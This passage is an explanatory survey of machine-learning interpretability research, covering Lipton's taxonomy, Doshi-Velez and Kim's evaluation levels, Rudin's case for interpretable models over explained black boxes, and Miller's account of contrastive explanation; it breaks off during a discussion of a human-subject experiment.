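# Interpretability as human understanding: Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, Rudin, and Miller

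## What Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim mean by interpretability

In machine learning, interpretability usually means whatever lets a person understand a model or its predictions. Research on it, also called "explainable AI", grew quickly in the 2010s as models moved into medicine, lending and the courts. Four papers from 2016 to 2019 shaped how the field talks about it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability by what a human can understand and proposed ways to test it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build models that need no separate explanation, preferably sparse ones that use few inputs. Tim Miller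 drew on philosophy and psychology to describe how people explain things to one another, and defined interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

### Models, accuracy and black boxes

A supervised model is a rule for predicting answers from inputs, which an algorithm fits to examples with known answers. The inputs, or features, might be a patient's age, temperature and blood tests, and the answer might be whether the patient died. Developers hold some examples back during training, and test accuracy is the share of these that the model gets right. Medical studies often report a related score, the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

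A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results; logistic regression turns that sum into a probability. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, so a single weight rarely means much by itself. People often call such a network a black box, meaning a model they cannot follow because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

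A model can have good test accuracy and still have learned the wrong thing. In the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball will do well on the held-out photographs too, since they come from the same set.

### What accuracy leaves out

Lipton starts from the fact that a test score can be computed for any model, black box or not, because it needs only predictions and correct answers. If people who already have the score still ask for an interpretation, they presumably want something the score does not measure. Lipton finds five such wants in the literature: trust, knowledge of causes, performance that carries over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Trust is the hardest of these to define.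 If it means confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy is enough and no interpretation is needed. If it means peace of mind, an explanation may provide it while serving no other purpose. The argument therefore shows that the score leaves something out, but not that an interpretation would provide it.

The standard example of such a gap comes from a mid-1990s project, recounted by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic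 patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was good enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk. Test accuracy could not reveal this problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

The researchers set the networks aside, although they knew several ways to fix the asthma error, such as removing that feature. They were worried about errors they had not discovered. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers had only inferred from the readable rules that the networks had the asthma error. The logistic regression had it too, but they could fix it there by changing one weight. Caruana (2022)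 later added that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care. Whether the asthma pattern is a fault therefore depends on how the model is used, which the test data do not show.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton finds that people want interpretability for several reasons and mean several things by it. He mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it computes.

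Transparency comes in three kinds. Simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole, means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this requirement might concern the size of the entire model or only the work needed for one prediction. The two can differ in a decision tree because a prediction follows a single path. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted 17 operations for one input and 32 for another in the same tree.

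Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

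Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualizations, lists of similar cases, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image whose change would most affect the output. People can explain their own decisions only in this way, since nobody can step through the workings of a brain. Such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers, for example, have disguised discrimination by citing "leadership" or "originality". If developers tune a system to satisfy its audience, its explanations may likewise be plausible but misleading. By 2018 Lipton was complaining that the literature had no rigorous standard for judging whether post-hoc explanations were correct,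 and that researchers sometimes just asked people which explanation they preferred.

### A large linear model against a small network

The distinctions matter most for the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton had already attacked it in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), on the website KDnuggets, with a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. Suppose there are 4,000. One prediction then takes 4,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which at five seconds each would occupy a person for eleven hours. A neural network with five inputs and one hidden layer of three units has 18 weights and 4 added constants, and anyone with a calculator can work through it in minutes. On simulatability the network wins. (In their experiment Slack and colleagues found that lay people ran tiny networks by hand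 about as reliably as logistic regressions, though they did worse when asked about a changed input.)

A summary of the few largest weights would not make the diabetes model understandable if the evidence is spread over thousands of features. The weights also lack stable meanings when features overlap. Sugar intake should raise the predicted risk of diabetes, but if the model also has blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts the weight to blood glucose, and sugar intake may even get a negative weight.

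Lipton gives deep networks some advantage in decomposability because they usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to match their accuracy. This seems too generous, since his definition also requires parameters and calculations to be intuitive, and a network's hidden units seldom are. Linear models indisputably have more algorithmic transparency.

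Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. What counts as "reasonable time" is vague, but because human capacities are limited, the vagueness can span only a few orders of magnitude. Each of these families includes models that exceed any such limit. A rule list can have thousands of rules and a tree can be too deep to follow, so interpretability depends on the particular model rather than its family.

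Caruana and colleagues built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model is a sum of 4,456 terms, each a separate curve for a single feature or a pair of features. They showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. They call the model intelligible, and in the sense of decomposability it largely is, because an expert can inspect or delete any one curve, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind at once.

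A defender of the popular belief may reply that it is unfair to compare a huge linear model with a tiny network, and that one should compare how the families behave as they grow. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They took classifiers with yes-or-no features and measured how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a prediction, such as whether changing at most *k* features could reverse it. This is easy to answer for a linear model by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the prediction, flipping the top *k*, and checking whether the prediction changes. For neural networks the question is NP-complete, which means that on standard assumptions no algorithm answers it quickly in every case. It is also easier for linear models than for neural networks to determine whether some set of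 at most *k* features guarantees the prediction whatever the others are. But counting exactly how many completions of a partly specified input the model would accept is equally hard for both. Counting is easier for decision trees than for linear models, though finding the smallest guaranteeing set is harder.

A follow-up, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), found that even for linear models, it is computationally hard to identify which features suffice across all inputs rather than for just one. A version of the popular belief is therefore sound for certain questions, which is close to what Lipton had asked for. But this does not help the person with the calculator, because the results measure how a computer's work grows with the size of the model. Barceló and colleagues also say that they do not offer the definitive notion of interpretability.

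Lipton's 2016 paper analyses the word "interpretability" and advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and then to show that it is. Only some of the senses refer to human limits. For example, a model can have algorithmic transparency because its training is proven to converge, even if no user could follow the model. The advice has had mixed success. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three terms but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the path from input to output can be examined, whereas Lipton was referring to the training procedure. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) would prefer researchers to stop promising "trust" or "debugging" in general and test each method on a narrow task, such as detecting whether an image model recognizes tennis rackets by the people holding them.

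### Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim commit to one definition of interpretability, adapted from a dictionary: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This makes the human reader part of the concept. It leaves "explanation" largely undefined, and they admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The definition depends mainly on the word "understandable", which they intend to make concrete through experiments.

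Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, a gap between the problem as formalized and what people want from the system. Developers can optimize and measure only what they have formalized, but an explanation lets a person check some of the rest. For instance, fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, and no one can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.

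Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. In the pneumonia case, which Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) also use in their tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, data from more patients at the same hospitals would have reduced the uncertainty, but the model would still have predicted that asthma is protective, with even more confidence.

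The step from incompleteness to explanation is the weaker part of the argument. An explanation exposes a gap only if it accurately describes the model and the reader notices what is wrong. Doctors could easily see that the asthma pattern was wrong. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data two decades later, their model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original project had not recognized either pattern. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanation is one way of making such gaps visible.

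In Doshi-Velez and Kim's account, high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability. They say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if the problem is so well studied, and the system so well validated in real use, that people trust it even though it is imperfect. They include aircraft collision avoidance among such systems, along with ad servers and postal sorting, even though a collision avoidance error can kill hundreds of people.

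This is consistent, but it leaves much to judgment. Nobody can list every way two aircraft might meet, so the formalization of collision avoidance is presumably incomplete too. The difference is that collision avoidance has a long record of use, and somebody has to decide when such a record is long enough and whether future conditions will resemble past ones. The pneumonia networks had excellent test scores but no record of use, and the researchers thought the clinical trial that could have produced one was too risky.

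### Three levels of evaluation

If "interpretable" means understandable to a human, then calling a model interpretable is a claim about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests of such a claim into three levels, from the most direct and hardest to run to the easiest.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. A good baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped them.
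- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, which lay people can do, so that experiments can be larger and cheaper.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Some formal property, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model, serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Two of their sample tasks for the middle level have become common. In forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. For an asthmatic pneumonia patient, the right answer would be "lower risk", even though a doctor knows this is false. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Forward simulation is close to Lipton's simulatability, except that the participant may work from a post-hoc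 explanation instead of the model itself.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments on people have validated them. Showing that a new method yields sparser models reveals something about interpretability only if someone has already established that sparser models of that kind are easier to understand. Intuition is not enough to determine, for example, whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. Plausible proxies can also mislead. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a study that Doshi-Velez and Kim co-wrote, new concepts slowed readers by around 20 seconds and extra length by around 10, so a count of lines would miss the larger effect.

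The condition also applies to a newer shortcut, in which a language model replaces the participant in a simulation test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanation. When they do, a good score reveals little about the explanation's quality.

Few researchers have met the condition. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that many studies of methods intended for human users include no controlled experiment on human subjects. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract and read the 253 that also mentioned some form of human evaluation. Only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their methods on people. The true share must be somewhat higher,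 since the search would miss any study whose abstract did not mention its participants, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. In some of the papers they read that had no human test, the researchers justified the omission by saying the method was explainable by design.

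## Rudin's case for interpretable models over explained black boxes

The best-known argument for making models interpretable by design comes from Rudin. In the 2019 version of her paper, she calls a model interpretable if developers have constrained its form so that it is either useful to someone or fits what is known about its domain. She offers no all-purpose definition, because the right constraints differ between domains. For tables of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, the usual constraint is sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

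A model can meet the second half of this definition even if nobody can follow how it works. For example, a developer can force a credit model's predicted risk to rise with every missed payment, even if the model has a million parameters. Rudin allows for this by describing a spectrum from lightly constrained models to fully transparent ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tightened the definition by requiring the constraints to make the model, its predictions or the data "more easily understood by humans", which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed.

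### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions and has four premises:

1. A separate explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
2. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, so people cannot trust it, or the black box either.
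3. Even where the outputs match, the explanation may rely on different features from the black box.
4. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.

If all this is right, anyone who accepts a black box with a doubtful explanation gets nothing in return.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first one's predictions. Her claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations of this kind, because a statement can leave out most of a model and still be true of it. One of her own examples is that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which she thinks many judges may not know. She also describes a lending model that might contain hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. An applicant who meets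 one of them can be told that it is the whole reason, since nothing else in the model could change the outcome. Miller found that people expect selected causes of this kind.

Rudin replies that partial explanations of black boxes tend to omit what matters. In one of her examples, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" highlights nearly the same pixels in a picture as the map for "flute". The maps show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. Another kind of explanation identifies a change that would have secured a rejected applicant's loan, such as $1,000 less debt. But a better-paid job might also have secured it, and the bank does not know which is easier for the applicant. These are good objections to particular methods, but they do not show that every partial explanation fails.

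If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the 10% where they disagree is the easier problem, because anyone who can run both models can find those cases and discard the explanation. In the 90% where the outputs agree, the models may still have reached them for different reasons, so the agreement rate is only an upper limit on how often the explanation is faithful. Rudin adds that whoever has to find a fault must examine two models instead of one.

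### What ProPublica concluded about COMPAS

Rudin's main example of two models producing matching outputs for different reasons is a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Its reporters fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after they accounted for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thinks they confused their model with the one they were studying. COMPAS appears to depend nonlinearly on age, and black defendants in the data were younger on average. A linear model misjudges the effect of youth, and its race term can then account for some of the error even if COMPAS never uses race.

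*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), by Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, reports that COMPAS depends heavily on age, but not as strongly on criminal history or proxies for race. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had already called ProPublica's statistics faulty in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). Neither paper proves that COMPAS ignores race, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues still describe its dependence on race as unclear.

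A critic could answer that there are better ways to find out which features a model uses, such as changing a single input and seeing whether the output changes. Rudin replies that outsiders may be unable to query a proprietary model at all. That is true, but it makes secrecy the obstacle rather than complexity. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova objected that very simple statistics had exposed unfairness in other systems without anyone interpreting the models. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied that interpretability also helps people catch data-entry errors, addresses concerns about due process, and lets a judge weigh facts that are not in the database. For example, a judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age can hardly decide how many to take off for completing a drug treatment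 program.

### A three-rule alternative

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could do the same job as COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the best short list of if-then rules. From the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

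- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Over ten rounds of testing on held-out people, lists almost identical to this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, against 66.0% for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. The two also made similar errors by race, wrongly flagging black defendants more often and wrongly clearing white defendants more often. Because the rule list does not mention race, Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could account for the disparity. Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.4 crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for white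 defendants.

The comparison with COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it. Another result from the same experiment gives the accuracy premise more support. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and several other complex methods did not differ significantly in accuracy from the rule list either. Rudin and colleagues value the list because people can see what it computes and criticize it, but they do not recommend that courts use it.

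Rudin also argues that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS involves more than 130 entries. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With the three entries the rule list needs, about 3% would.

But the 73% is the share of forms with at least one error, and an error on the form doesn't necessarily affect the score. COMPAS's owner, equivant, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 article, that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the other items concern a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of 137 items. At the same error rate, 23% of people would have an error in at least one of 26 items, and 6% would have one in at least one of six. Many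 of those errors would be too small to move anyone into a different risk category.

### How CORELS weighs size against error

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × size,

where size is the number of rules and λ is the amount of training error the developer would accept to remove one rule. Suppose a list of 3 rules has an error rate of 34% and a list of 10 rules has 32%. With λ at 0.01, the short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the short list wins. With λ at 0.001 the scores are 0.343 and 0.330, and the long list wins. The two tie when λ is just under 0.003.

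There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest score that any list with a given beginning could reach. If that score is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, it discards every list with that beginning. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, with a proof that no other list made from the same candidate rules scores better.

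### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Rudin says it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She formed this view while predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Fixing the data improved performance much more, and the engineers could help with that once they could read the models. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* (2023), she recalls that their objection to a model that relied on the number of neutral cables exposed a flaw in the database. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and reported no loss of accuracy.

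The pneumonia project is an awkward case for this view because its features were meaningful, yet the neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression. Rudin's general answer to such gaps is that people often compare modern complex methods with outdated simple ones. Older tree-building algorithms, for example, choose one question at a time and never go back to correct a bad choice. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give a standard test problem on which a 1984 algorithm built a tree with 16 endpoints that is right 69% of the time on new cases. A modern optimizer found a tree with only 9 endpoints that is right 73% of the time, so the older tree was less accurate because of how the algorithm searched, not because the model was simple.

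They concede that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, especially when the models are very small, but they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their flexible definition of interpretability makes this hard to refute, because a developer who finds five rules too few can allow fifty and still call the result interpretable. Lipton doubted that rule lists are inherently interpretable because they can grow so long.

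### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model has 33% error and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains all models of that type with up to 34% error. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

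*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, sets out conditions under which this works. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some small distance, measured by how much their predictions differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains four complex models, each more than twice that distance from the others. No simple model can then be within that small distance of two of them, so at least four simple models must be nearly as accurate.

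The argument makes simple accurate models likely but does not guarantee them, because it assumes that simple models can approximate complex ones, which is not always true. Imagine a machine with twenty switches, set at random, that lights up exactly when an odd number of them are on. A model that ignores even one switch will be right only half the time, so no sparse model can be accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is easy to construct cases where the Rashomon set is extremely small, although most real tabular datasets seem to have a large one.

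Later work tried to explain why large Rashomon sets are so common. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute them to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes themselves. Two people with the same record may differ in whether they are arrested again, perhaps because one of them found a job. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. The researchers prove this for several kinds of noise.
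2. This variability widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They support this step with a mathematical bound, which nobody can calculate in practice because it depends on the whole population.
3. Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models. In simulations on real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are close to the best. The researchers prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it on 19 datasets.

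Noise in the outcomes helps simple models by shrinking the accuracy advantage of complex ones. Suppose a complex model has 10% error and a simple one 15%, and then a fifth of the outcomes flip at random. The complex model's error rises to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26% and the simple model's to 29%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. The variance of the complex model's error on a single case also roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19, so it takes more data to tell the two models apart.

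This fits criminal justice and much of medicine, where outcomes are hard to predict even with good records. It gives less reason for optimism in other fields. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin remarks that problems without noise may show the Rashomon effect less strongly.

### Images and prototype networks

A clear photograph of a bird has little noise, but it also has no ready-made features for recognizing the bird, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Language poses a similar difficulty. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) accept that deep networks lead in computer vision but say they have no advantage on most other problems. Rudin therefore wants image-recognition networks to reason in a way people can follow.

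Her main example is ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches taken from training images. It learns ten prototypes for each of 200 species. For a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarity scores by weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. She says the comparisons are the network's actual computation, not an explanation added afterwards.

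That is true of the final steps, but an ordinary deep network calculates the similarity scores, and they may not match human judgments of similarity. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that changes too small for people to see could make ProtoPNet match its prototypes to arbitrary parts of a photograph. JPEG compression could also sharply lower the similarity scores without visibly changing the image.

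The first tests of these networks on people came in the same year. In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited nearly 1,000 participants to evaluate ProtoPNet, a tree-shaped relative called ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heatmaps. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they were shown four predictions with explanations, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their similarity judgments also differed from the prototype networks' judgments. These were the results even though the researchers had simplified the task after pilot studies. They hid most of ProtoPNet's technical details and asked participants to make only the last two decisions in a ProtoTree, because its 511 decision points had proved overwhelming.

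Later designs did not clearly solve the problem. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of matches from several such networks. Only one newer network, TesNet, beat the original ProtoPNet at finding matches that people judged similar. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, wrote that the supposed advantage of prototype networks over post-hoc explanations had long been "strictly theoretical". They found that ProtoPNet's scores on an automated benchmark depend on whether researchers display its matches as boxes or as similarity maps. So even an explanation that is part of the computation can mislead people about what the network has recognized.

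### The proposed mandate

In 2019 Rudin suggested a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The seller would have to show that no such model exists. She expected the rule to exclude proprietary models for predicting reoffending and possibly some for credit scoring. Since companies would earn less from models that anyone can copy, she proposed paying developers a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She also warned that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work.

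The rule would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide what counts as equal performance and what counts as interpretable, and Rudin offers no general test for interpretability. Sellers would have little incentive to search hard for a simple model, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. Her weaker alternative avoids some of these problems by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box.

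They would sometimes face a real choice. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report on a keynote by Rudin, describes a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model using those differences. The new model performed only "nearly as well", so the strict rule would still allow the black box.

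In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan. She adds that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models. A good safety record alone might not satisfy her. Doshi-Velez and Kim say aircraft collision avoidance doesn't need interpretability because long use has validated it, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues want interpretability even in very reliable self-driving cars, so that investigators can find out why one crashed.

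## Miller's account of explanation and the tests on people

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the person who asks for an explanation, whereas Rudin judges an explanation by whether it matches the model. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He believes the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

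Miller, following Biran and Cotton, defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An observer can gain this understanding from an explanation, or from a system whose decisions are easier to follow in the first place. A justification differs from an explanation because it argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A bank might justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's debts, even if its model never considered them.

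### Four findings about everyday explanation

Miller draws four main conclusions from this literature:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the alternative they have in mind is the foil.
- People select causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the air, but people blame its faulty seals, because there is oxygen at every launch and faulty seals are rare.
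- Causes matter more than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did.
- Explanation is social. A good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask for more.

Miller illustrates the role of the foil with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in photographs. These are some of the features it uses:

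| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows the animal has eight legs, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training images. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods. A list of the features behind the label would not supply these later answers, which concern the program's method, data and purpose.

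Now suppose the user asks why an image shows a fly rather than a beetle. The animal's six legs helped to identify it as a fly, but they don't explain the difference because beetles also have six legs. Of the five features, only the number of eyes differs. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton) held that such an explanation should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

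The foil sometimes leaves more than one possible answer. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features, so the program could equally well have mentioned wings. People then choose using other criteria, such as which cause is unusual or which one the listener doesn't know about.

People also often leave the foil unstated when they ask why. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Miller suggests a system could assume the user is comparing the case with a normal one. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil, since people may just be curious about how something came about.

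### Why a good explanation can be a poor audit

Suppose a doctor wants to know why the pneumonia model gave one patient a lower risk than another. If only the first patient has asthma, the answer may expose the model's mistake. If both have asthma, a good contrastive explanation will leave asthma out and mention, for example, their ages. That explanation is true and relevant, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. The doctor would have to choose a pair in which only one patient has asthma to find it.

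Miller limits the paper mainly to everyday explanations, which address why a particular event occurred. Whether a model treats asthma as protective is a question about a general relationship, so it is unfair to fault him for not answering it. But an explanation that satisfies a user may not satisfy an inspector.

A harder problem is that explainers may have aims of their own. Miller thinks truth matters in an explanation, but he writes that a less likely explanation that convinces people may sometimes be better if the goal is to win trust. He also recommends that systems keep a separate model for explaining themselves, possibly only an approximation, and he would consider this even for decision trees. Rudin objects to using a separate model for explanation.

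An explanation can do harm just by leaving something out. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The bank deliberately does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

There is also some evidence that short, selective explanations teach people less. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which participants received explanations of song recommendations. Explanations that covered all the causes improved participants' understanding of the system more than accurate but incomplete ones, even when the complete explanations contained errors. Participants understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, though these required more effort.

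### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues found human tests in only 128 explainable-AI papers, or 0.7%, which supports Miller's complaint about intuition. To find possible tests, they searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

This search was too narrow. Its terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so it would have missed the largest experiment described below, whose abstract mentions 3,800 participants. Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers and work in other languages. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that only one in five included tests with users. That share is nearly thirty times their own figure and probably a better guide to prominent research.

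Not all of the 128 tests were informative. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Of 11 papers that cited an earlier call by Miller and colleagues for tests on people, five did not run any.

### Visible models and complicated rules

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people benefit from a simple model whose workings they can see. Lay participants estimated New York apartment prices using a linear model. Some had a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, while the rest saw only its predictions. The two models agreed on almost every apartment, so any difference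 in participants' behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, a task Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended and called forward simulation. But they did not follow the model any more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

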